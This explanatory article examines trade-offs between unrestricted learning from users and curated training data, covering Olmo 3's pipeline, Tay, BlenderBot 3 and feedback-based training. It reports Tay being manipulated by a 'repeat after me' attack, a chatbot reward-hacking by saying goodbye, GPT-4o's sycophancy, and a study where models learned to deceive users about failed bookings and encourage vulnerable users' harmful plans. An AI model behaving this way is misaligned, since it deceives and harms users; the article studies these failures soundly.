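# Trade-offs between unrestricted learning and curated training data for AI systems

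## How AI systems take in data, and how developers choose it

Modern AI systems acquire most of their abilities through training, which automatically adjusts them using data, rather than from rules that programmers write by hand. Developers therefore have to decide what data a system may learn from. Unrestricted learning means training on whatever users or the open web supply, with little or no selection. Curated training data is material that developers have selected, filtered, rewritten or written for training. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually learn from a mixture of both, which changes between stages of training.

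Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of a word) and more than a billion images. The material comes from public datasets, Anthropic's own web crawler, licensed collections, physical texts, the output of other AI models, and users. Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions when a user sends feedback or otherwise allows it. The company filters out illegal content.

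### What a training update does

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The parameters start out random, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), so the first predictions are no better than chance.

Training repeats one small operation many times. The computer takes a passage from the training data, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and calculates an error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. The error is 4.6 if that probability was 1% and 0.7 if it was 50%. The computer then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would reduce the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces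 it. In practice, each update averages over a batch of many passages.

The update raises the probability of whatever text the batch contains, whether it is true or false, courteous or abusive. Each passage makes only small changes to numbers that countless other passages also change, and the model doesn't keep it as a separate entry. Developers who later regret including a document therefore cannot look it up inside the model and delete it, which is a strong reason to choose data before training.

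### From pretraining to deployment

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, publishes the data and code behind its Olmo models, so outsiders can follow each stage and see the actual quantities involved. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages and most of the rest from academic documents and computer code. The web portion began as 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, languages other than English, and garbled or repetitive text, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, and the final mix drew on 3.15 billion, roughly one in eighty of the original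 documents. Programs selected these by rough signs of quality, without any person reading them, and the writers' opinions and mistakes remained in the text.

Midtraining is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses higher-quality or specialised text. It typically takes 100 to 500 billion tokens, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), and its main purpose is to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, which strengthens habits the model already shows. Olmo 3 used 100 billion tokens, with a large share of mathematics, code, questions with answers and worked reasoning. During this stage, the smaller Olmo 3 model's average score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 on mathematics tests and from 19.8 to 31.9 on coding tests, although the stage added less than 2% to the text it had trained on.

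Some of that gain may come from the training schedule, since developers usually shrink the updates towards the end of training. Ettinger and colleagues therefore also ran small trials with a control, to separate the effect of the data from that of the schedule. One run used 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset and 5 billion of web text, and the comparison run used 10 billion tokens of web text alone. When they tried Reddit discussions that another model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions, the gain over web text was much smaller, at a little more than 2 points on multiple-choice tests outside science and mathematics.

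These two stages produce the base model, which continues text fluently but is generally not yet fit for practical use. Post-training turns it into an assistant.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example inputs paired with the answers it should give, and its error is measured only on the answers. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 had about 2.3 million such examples. About 80,000 of the inputs came from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot. The Olmo team sorted these conversations by topic and removed or reduced the image requests and the many greetings. Another model, DeepSeek R1, wrote the answers, so users supplied the questions but none of the text the model was to imitate. A further step, preference tuning, used 200,000 pairs of answers, one better and one worse.

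In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores rather than example answers. Developers give the model a prompt, rate several of its responses, and update its parameters to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT. The score, called the reward signal, usually depends on whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Programs checked the answers where possible, and another model judged the rest.

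Deployment follows, when the public starts using the model. Developers can restrict data at every stage. Ai2's release announcement, *Olmo 3* (2025), invites other developers to swap in specialised text during midtraining, change the post-training, or start again from an earlier saved version. The kind of control differs between stages. A pretraining filter has to run automatically over trillions of tokens. A team can inspect a fair sample of its fine-tuning examples and rewrite the bad ones. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the text, so developers control the prompts and the scoring.

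### Learning after release

A deployed model can keep learning in three ways, which differ in what changes and in who can review the material beforehand.

With immediate updates, the system adjusts its parameters during or right after each conversation, so what one user types changes the model that the next user uses. Only an automatic filter is fast enough to block an input before it changes the model.

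In periodic retraining, a model's parameters stay fixed while the company collects logs and ratings. Developers then select training data from these records, train a new version, test it and release it. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024, each with new post-training, and the April 2025 update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such revisions are now so ordinary that the data disclosures in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also apply to all later releases in that model's lifecycle.

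An AI system can also take in data by storing notes, without changing the model's parameters. The system saves some text, such as a user's preferences or a lesson from a failed task, and places it in the model's input next time. ChatGPT's memory of its users works this way. A note affects only the conversations the system adds it to, and deleting the note ends its influence, which is not true of information in the parameters. The drawback is that notes take up space in the model's input.

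Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured that drawback in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*. They object that developers usually deploy models that gain nothing from use. They had small models play two text-based puzzle games without being told the rules and write down what they had learned after each game. The share of puzzles solved rose as the notes grew, then levelled off as the notes filled the input. The researchers then trained the models, working without notes, to match the predictions of frozen copies that had them. This moved the lessons into the parameters and raised performance past the earlier ceiling, and repeating the cycle raised it again. Notes and retraining can thus build on each other, and a lesson that began as deletable text can end up in the parameters. However, the games gave clear feedback on whether a move worked, which conversations with the public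 seldom do.

### One formula for the choices

Almost all of these decisions fit into one expression. Let x be an item of training data, error(x) the model's prediction error on it, and w(x) a weight that states how much the item counts. Training adjusts the parameters so as to

minimise Σ w(x) · error(x)

where Σ means the sum over all items. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, show that pretraining, midtraining, supervised fine-tuning and suitable forms of reinforcement learning all minimise a weighted error of this type. What separates the stages is which data they use, in what proportions, and when.

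Unrestricted learning gives every item that arrives a weight w of 1. A filter uses a word list or a trained classifier to remove some items, which sets their weights to 0. Upsampling sets some weights above 1 to make a kind of text more frequent than it naturally is. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) splits each such method into two parts: a function that scores each item's usefulness, and a rule that turns the score into a number of copies.

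The Olmo 3 team used quality to decide how often each web page should appear in the training data. They sorted pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. In one of their illustrations, the worst 40% of pages are dropped and the best 5% appear seven times. They chose seven as the limit by experiment, because repeating a page soon stops helping. They had also compared this approach with a plain filter at a smaller scale, building sets of 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion. Repeating the top 5% several times and filling the remaining space with single copies of other pages gave better results than keeping one copy of each page in the best quarter.

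Rewriting changes the training text itself. Ettinger and colleagues used Qwen3, an open model, to rewrite web pages about mathematics that had already passed a quality filter. In a short trial, they trained a model on the resulting 5.6 billion tokens, and its scores rose by 18.5 points on one mathematics test and 27.4 on another. They compared these scores with the model's scores before the trial, so additional training of any sort may account for part of the gains.

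In reinforcement learning, the weights come from the rewards. Song and colleagues give wrong answers a weight of 0 and right answers a weight of 1 divided by the share of attempts that succeeded. If two of eight attempts at a problem are right, each right answer gets a weight of 4; if all eight are right, each gets a weight of 1. The weights add up to 8 in both cases, so a hard problem gets as much total weight as an easy one, provided the model solves it at least once. Other common methods give poor answers a negative weight, which directly lowers their probability.

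The formula accounts for timing only if w can change during training. Song and colleagues let w change in a small model they trained from scratch, and found that blending the stages gave higher accuracy on reasoning puzzles than running them one after another with the same amount of computing. The formula doesn't cover stored notes, because they involve no training, but someone still has to select them.

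### What a filter gets wrong, and what is at stake

Developers who filter training data for safety want to keep particular knowledge out of the model, such as how to make a biological weapon. This knowledge is the target domain, and the knowledge the filter should leave intact, such as the rest of biology, is the retained domain. Precision is the share of removed documents that should have been removed. When it is low, the filter removes too much of the retained domain. Recall is the share of target-domain documents that the filter removes. When it is low, too much of the target domain stays in the training data. For example, if a filter should remove 300 documents but removes 200, 150 of them correctly, its precision is 75% and its recall is 50%.

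The Olmo 3 team ran into both kinds of mistake when they tried to remove test questions from the midtraining data so that the model could not memorise the answers. The first version of their filter had a recall failure, because a fault in preparing the text made it miss the questions of a well-known reading test. For multiple-choice tests, they improved precision by matching whole answers instead of the letters A to D, which also appear throughout unrelated text. Many filters remove an item when its score reaches a threshold, and moving that threshold usually improves one measure and worsens the other.

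No setting of the weights is best for everything, and the case for or against a choice of data depends on three questions, the first of which is what the model can do. Ettinger and colleagues tried one midtraining mix weighted towards mathematics, code and reasoning, and another weighted towards general questions and answers. The first scored 60.8 on mathematics and 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside the sciences; the second scored 27.5 and 78.1. Their final mix came close to the better score on each, at 57.3 and 77.4, so careful mixing can sometimes reduce this kind of trade-off substantially.

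Test scores measure little of how a model behaves, such as whether it flatters, insults or deceives people. Developers who remove offensive text from the training data may also remove the text from which a model learns to recognise offence.

Under unrestricted learning, anyone who can publish a page, rate an answer or hold a conversation can influence what a system learns. In 2016, Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse within a day of its launch. Some people may go further and plant material to change how a model behaves, which is called data poisoning. Curation narrows that access, but it gives that influence to the people who write the blocklists, train the classifiers and decide what counts as quality. Users can seldom inspect those people's choices as closely as they can inspect Ai2's.

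## Training on what users say

Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted abuse within a day of its launch in 2016 and is often cited as a warning against letting a system learn from the public. But Microsoft never published Tay's design, and users may have got some of the worst posts by asking for them. Later projects show more clearly how developers can turn conversations into training data and how much the model improves as a result.

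### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated the speech of Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe on 23 March 2016. The company described it as research into conversational understanding. Microsoft wrote on the launch page that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in Snopes, 2016). According to the launch page, the developers had mined public data and added material from a staff that included improvisational comedians, so Tay's starting material was partly curated.

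Vanian (2016) noted on launch day, in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence*, that Microsoft gave no details of the AI techniques behind Tay. Microsoft did disclose that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* reports that the bot tracked users' nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status if they volunteered these details. Storing such a profile doesn't require retraining, so the promise of a "smarter" Tay doesn't establish that the bot was retraining itself as it talked.

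In about 16 hours Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of which denied the Holocaust or called for genocide. Microsoft took it offline shortly after midnight and deleted many of the tweets. According to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), many of the nastiest tweets just repeated what a user had typed after the command "repeat after me". Users of the message board 4chan had spent hours trying to provoke the bot, and that afternoon one of them posted instructions for using the command. It is not publicly known whether an engineer wrote the command or the bot learned it.

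Other posts had no such prompt. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and posted "i love feminism now". Tay may have picked up such phrases from users during the day or assembled them from the public data it started with. In *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, Scherer (2016) described a progression from repeating abuse to producing it unprompted, but cited no evidence about how Tay worked.

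The best evidence that Tay learned is Microsoft's first statement. "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate," the company wrote, and it attributed them to the way some people were talking to the bot. It did not explain what the learning changed. Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, then apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He said some users had exploited a vulnerability in Tay in a coordinated attack, and he accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing it. He did not specify the vulnerability, as the BBC's Dave Lee (2016) pointed out in *Tay*.

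That omission matters because the possible causes call for different remedies. If most of the damage came from copying on request, Microsoft could have prevented it by removing that feature. If the bot was training on hostile messages, Microsoft needed a way to choose which messages the bot learned from. The company had little warning from past experience. Vanian reported that Xiaoice, an earlier Microsoft bot, was already talking with 15 million people in China, apparently without a major incident.

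Some of Scherer's arguments hold regardless of how Tay worked. A bad habit may come from thousands of small lessons taught by many people, some of whom meant no harm, so it can be hard to trace and unfair to blame on any one of them. He therefore expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption. He also recognized that restraints that keep a system from learning bad things may keep it from learning good ones.

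### BlenderBot 3

In August 2022 Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3, whose largest version had 175 billion parameters, on a public website for adults in the United States. Developers usually collected training conversations by paying crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, argued for public deployment instead. They said that paid conversations are expensive to collect in large numbers, and that because researchers' instructions largely determine the topics, the conversations may not match what people want from a chatbot. They also conceded that unpaid users may not care enough to give useful feedback and that some are hostile, citing Tay.

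The paper's full title describes an agent that "continually" learns, but an asterisk leads to a footnote explaining that the model trains in successive large batches, not live during conversations. The delay gives developers time to sort helpful users from hostile ones. Between batches, BlenderBot 3 adapted to individual users by storing notes. If someone mentioned a black cat, it could save "I have a black cat" and retrieve the line later. A classifier and a keyword list checked messages from both the user and the bot, and the bot changed the subject when either check flagged a message.

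The simplest way to train on users' words is imitation, which means training the model to predict the user's side of the conversation. Meta did this successfully with LIGHT, a fantasy text-adventure game in which both sides talk in much the same way. Imitation suits an assistant badly, because people give an assistant instructions and don't want it to give them instructions.

Imitating its users would also have made BlenderBot 3 worse, judging by crowdworkers' ratings of a sample of messages. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that the crowdworkers rated 66.3% of the users' messages as good, against 83.1% of the bot's, and 10.3% of the users' messages as inappropriate, against 1.1% of the bot's.

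Users' reactions to the bot's answers are more promising. Before the public launch, Meta compared several kinds of feedback in an experiment with crowdworkers. An earlier and smaller model, BlenderBot 2, gave good responses 33.2% of the time. Training on free-form comments raised this to 37.0%, and training on better answers that the crowdworkers suggested raised it to 40.3%. Training on corrections to particular steps, such as a badly chosen search query, raised it to 42.0%. More detailed feedback helped more, but it takes more effort, and people chatting for fun may not bother to give it.

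By 2023 the public site had collected more than 353,000 conversations. Xu and colleagues used part of them to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x, by making high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Evaluators rated 94.4% of its responses as good, compared with 85.3% for the original. This gain can't be attributed to users' feedback alone, because the model that scored the responses had also learned from crowdworkers' judgements. Users had rated fewer than one in twenty of the bot's messages, so most conversations contained no explicit feedback.

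### Learning from the user's next message

People who never click a rating button often reveal what they thought of an answer when they reply to it. They report that the code crashed, ask for a shorter version, or repeat an instruction that the model ignored. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use these replies to train models through self-distillation. Distillation normally trains one model to match another's predictions, but in self-distillation a model learns to match the predictions it makes itself when it has more information.

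The procedure works as follows:

1. The computer takes three parts of a conversation: the history up to the user's request (x), the answer (y) and the user's next message (o).
2. It runs the model on x and records the probability of each token in y.
3. It adds o to the prompt, labelled as a future message from the user, and runs the same model over the same answer again. The model doesn't write a new answer.
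4. For each token, it calculates how much the probability has shifted.
5. It adjusts the parameters so that, without seeing o, the model becomes more likely to produce the tokens whose probability rose and less likely to produce those whose probability fell.

For the i-th token of the answer, the shift is

Aᵢ = log p(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log p(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that the answer should have been a single word. On the second reading, the model assigns lower probabilities to the words after "YES". If the probability of one of them drops from 50% to 10%, its shift is log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6, and training pushes its probability down. A token that rises from 50% to 80% has a shift of about +0.5, and training pushes its probability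 up. Each token's shift serves as its weight w in the general training formula, so nobody has to label the answer as good or bad.

The method depends on the model understanding the user's reply. It also needs some protection against replies unrelated to the answer, which are common in real conversations. When a user received a draft email and then asked for the product of two numbers, the shifts were close to zero, so the exchange would have changed the model very little.

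Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on logs from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that also supplied prompts for Olmo 3. They started with WildFeedback, a selection of about 3% of WildChat weighted towards conversations in which users complain, correct the model or ask for revisions. They removed conversations without a follow-up message, which left 14,000 conversations with about 50,000 usable exchanges. For comparison, they drew an equally large random sample from WildChat. The scores below, in per cent, are for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

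| Test | Before training | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against another model's answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Mathematics and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

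The gains were modest, and selected conversations produced larger gains than random ones. Training on random conversations raised scores slightly on three of the five tests and lowered them slightly on the other two. Results also varied between models. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on mathematics and coding, while two versions of Olmo 3 gained less than 2 points on any test.

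GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in these logs, so the models might have improved just from seeing another system's work. To check this, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers directly, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Some of the answers came from models weaker than the one in training, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. The useful information was therefore in the users' replies, which a developer would lose by training only on the answers.

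The same procedure can adapt a model to one person's preferences. In a summarising task, a second model simulated a user who liked concise, casual, beginner-friendly text, and also judged the results. It rated the trained model's summaries above the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. When the simulated user switched to the opposite taste after 250 interactions, further training soon reversed the model's style. In another test, a model learned three compatible preferences in succession, over 500 interactions each, and kept the earlier ones. Real people are less consistent than these simulated users and would probably be harder to learn from.

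Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions about how people reply, the method implicitly maximises the user's own hidden measure of a good answer, which may have little to do with truth or safety. They warn that a user could steer the model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour by repeatedly encouraging evasive, misleading or forbidden answers, and that the method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". They suggest that developers could add principles to the prompt for the second reading to guide how the model interprets the user's reply. None of the five tests measures whether a model resists a user who wants something harmful.

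### Learning from written lessons

Online experiential learning turns interactions into readable notes before training. Dong and colleagues used it to move lessons about puzzle games from such notes into a model's parameters. The model plays the games on the user's end, and the transcripts go to the developer's server. There, the model reads the transcripts one at a time, along with the lessons so far, and adds new lessons, such as a likely rule or a useful strategy.

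In the training stage, the model writes its own responses from saved points in other games, and its predictions are adjusted towards those of a frozen copy that is given the lessons. As in self-distillation from replies, the training signal is the difference that extra text makes to a model's predictions. The server doesn't need to run the game or receive a score from it.

Written lessons helped the model more than raw transcripts did. On Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target, a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 7.5% of the time unaided. Its success rate was 10.9% with raw transcripts in its input and 7.8% after training on them. With written lessons, the corresponding rates were 18.2% and 21.4%. Much of the benefit therefore came from turning transcripts into general lessons before learning from them, which is itself a kind of curation.

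A small model improved more when trained on its own lessons than on a stronger model's. On Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses a small grid without falling into holes, a model with 1.7 billion parameters succeeded 7.3% of the time at first. Training on lessons that a 4-billion-parameter model had written from its own games raised this to 22.7%, while training on lessons from the smaller model's games raised it to 31.1%. This is a counterexample to the assumption, which developers who curate data often make, that material from a better source makes a better lesson. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's strategies were beyond the smaller one's abilities.

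New training can also damage old skills. The smaller model followed instructions about as well as before when it trained on its own responses, as this method requires, but clearly worse when it imitated responses written by the copy that had the lessons.

The written stage has a practical advantage for safety because the lessons from a batch of games fill at most 8,192 tokens, so a developer could read them and remove any bad ones before they changed the model's parameters. Self-distillation from replies produces no such list, although developers can inspect the shifts token by token. But in a conversation, unlike in these games, a lesson could rest on a user's mistake or lie, and a reviewer might not recognise it as false.

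### What users supply, and on what terms

The strongest reason to learn from users is that they bring real tasks. Conversation logs show what people wanted and where the model failed, including on requests that the makers of a curated dataset may not have thought of. Developers can get part of this benefit without training on users' judgements, as the Olmo 3 team did by taking only users' questions from WildChat.

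The case for learning new facts from users is weaker. Users mention events more recent than the training data, but they can be wrong, and a model can look facts up without any training. Shuster and colleagues compared answers about recent news from BlenderBot 3, which searched the web, with those from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model without search. Judges found BlenderBot 3 more up to date in 82% of comparisons, but they rated the two about equally truthful and InstructGPT slightly more sensible. BlenderBot 3 sometimes copied search results that were outdated or wrong, and a model that learned facts from users would have the same problem.

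Personal preferences are the hardest thing to curate in advance because they differ from person to person. They are also awkward to store in shared parameters. When the simulated user's taste flipped, the new preference replaced the old one, so two real users with opposite tastes could keep overwriting each other's preferences in a shared model. Stored notes or a separate copy of the model for each person would avoid that conflict.

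All of this depends on users' permission to use their conversations. Tay's users could delete their profiles, but Microsoft reserved the right to keep anonymised conversations for up to a year. Visitors to BlenderBot 3 had to accept terms that let Meta release selected conversations for research after removing identifying details, but they could untick a box to exclude a conversation. Anthropic also depends on users' permission, which they can give by sending feedback.

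These terms also affect what a model learns, because people who agree to share their conversations, or who send feedback, may want different things from those who don't. People who later change their minds can stop future use of their conversations, but can't easily remove what a model has already learned from them.

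## Training on what users approve of

Users can rate an answer with one tap, and reinforcement learning needs only a number. Developers therefore convert ratings, and behaviour such as keeping or deleting a piece of code, into a reward signal and train the model to increase it. But a thumbs-up shows only that somebody liked the answer, whereas a written complaint can show what was wrong with it. People sometimes like answers that are false or bad for them, and training then produces more of those answers.

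### From a reaction to a reward

Users rate few of the answers they receive. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about one message in a thousand on Meta's AI chatbot received a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to an answer. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, including new ones that no user has seen, so the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to estimate how likely a user was to react to an answer with a heart. They used a million past answers and the conversations that led up to them, sampling those with hearts more heavily so that they made up a tenth of the data.

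Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. Giving hearts to an extra 10% of answers was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people can return to a product that doesn't benefit them.

Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average predicted score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get different versions. But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. It also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users seldom react warmly to a refusal.

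The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot, varying only the weight on hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Other reward models, trained on expert annotators' judgements, scored those two qualities.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
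| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise means roughly 128 hearts per 100,000 answers instead of 100. Safety scores also fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts. The goodbyes arose because people tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation, which made past answers containing "bye" twice as likely as others to have one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still typing. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

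### Why approval can part from benefit

Some of the gap between approval and benefit comes from when and why people press the button. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict thumbs-up reactions and whether a user would carry on chatting, and found several biases:

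- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions.
- Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs greatly between romantic role play and image generation, for example, so a predictor can score well by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the answer.
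- The predictor gave too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed before the answer.

Nie and colleagues concluded that these predictors were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, and used them to help rank candidate answers instead. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the next version trains on the one with the highest combined score. A biased predictor can still lead to the wrong choice, but only among answers that existing models have written, whereas reinforcement learning can keep pushing a model towards whatever the predictor overrates.

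Better prediction wouldn't remove the rest of the gap between what users approve of and what helps them. Users can't mark down an error that nobody has noticed, and they usually react to advice before they know how it turned out. Some also like to hear that they are right.

### When the flattering answer wins

An invented example shows how a developer can train a model to flatter without meaning to. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the developer's own reward and 0.5 with users. A flattering answer scores 0.6 with the developer and 0.9 with users. Let u be the weight on user approval and 1 − u the weight on the developer's reward. The combined scores are

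candid: 0.8(1 − u) + 0.5u = 0.8 − 0.3u

flattering: 0.6(1 − u) + 0.9u = 0.6 + 0.3u

The candid and flattering answers score equally when u, the weight on approval, is one third. When u is 0.2, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. When u is 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65.

The tipping point depends on the size of each preference. If the developer's reward scores the candid answer higher by d, and users score the flattering one higher by g, the flattering answer gets the higher combined score once u exceeds d/(d + g). In this example, the tipping point is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third. If the developer's reward barely detects flattery, so that d is only 0.05, it falls to about 11%. A developer who has no good measure of flattery therefore doesn't know how much weight on approval is safe.

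A developer can also cross the line without lowering any existing weight. Suppose the old reward keeps a weight of 1 and the developer adds user approval with a weight of 0.6. Approval then carries 0.6/1.6 of the total, or 37.5%, and the flattering answer wins. (Meta's weights for hearts are not directly comparable, because each of its rewards applied to a separate set of prompts.)

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

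OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update also included changes such as fresher data and better use of memory, and each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them.

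OpenAI's usual pre-release tests gave little warning. The company scores a model on fixed sets of questions, then runs an A/B test with a small number of users. The model generally did well on the questions, and the users liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the winning version, which staff called HH, also made people more likely to return daily. Their New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

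The people who tried the model by hand were less happy. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that HH had "felt off". It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

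OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its own guidelines discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and launched the model because the trial users had liked it. It later said this was the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. More seriously, OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

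It is unclear how much of this the thumbs-up signal caused. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. But OpenAI called its fuller diagnosis an early assessment, and it hasn't published a comparison of the same update with and without the new signal. The reporters say the restored version, from late March, was also too flattering, so the signal added in April can't explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy.

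OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an early trial for volunteers. In its first statement, it had said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. Measuring long-term satisfaction should help when people come to regret an answer, but less when they keep enjoying the flattery.

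The commercial pressure remained. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Sycophancy has also persisted while some other faults have faded. Stanford researchers found that nearly half of the weaknesses they examined in language models had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. Three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with the user, according to the Russian news report by Gubailovsky, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*.

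### An earlier warning from simulated users

Before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown that this kind of training could produce behavior much worse than flattery. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that had already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated its answers. In each round, the researchers trained the model on the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers, then collected new conversations. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

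They built four settings in which a user's approval might plausibly reward the wrong thing:

| Setting | What went wrong with approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes encouragement | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | The booking tool fails out of the user's sight, and the user dislikes hearing about errors | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip |
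| Advice on a decision | The user is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, and enjoys it at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | The user hints at an opinion and likes agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had shown almost none of it outside the advice setting. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

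At first, every simulated user gave ratings that the model could exploit. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value an uncomfortable truth, so the researchers divided the users into two groups. Most users, whose profiles implied independence, rated responsible advice highly. The rest, whose profiles implied gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the profiles didn't state that these users were gullible. This behaviour earns the highest possible reward because it gives each group what it approves of.

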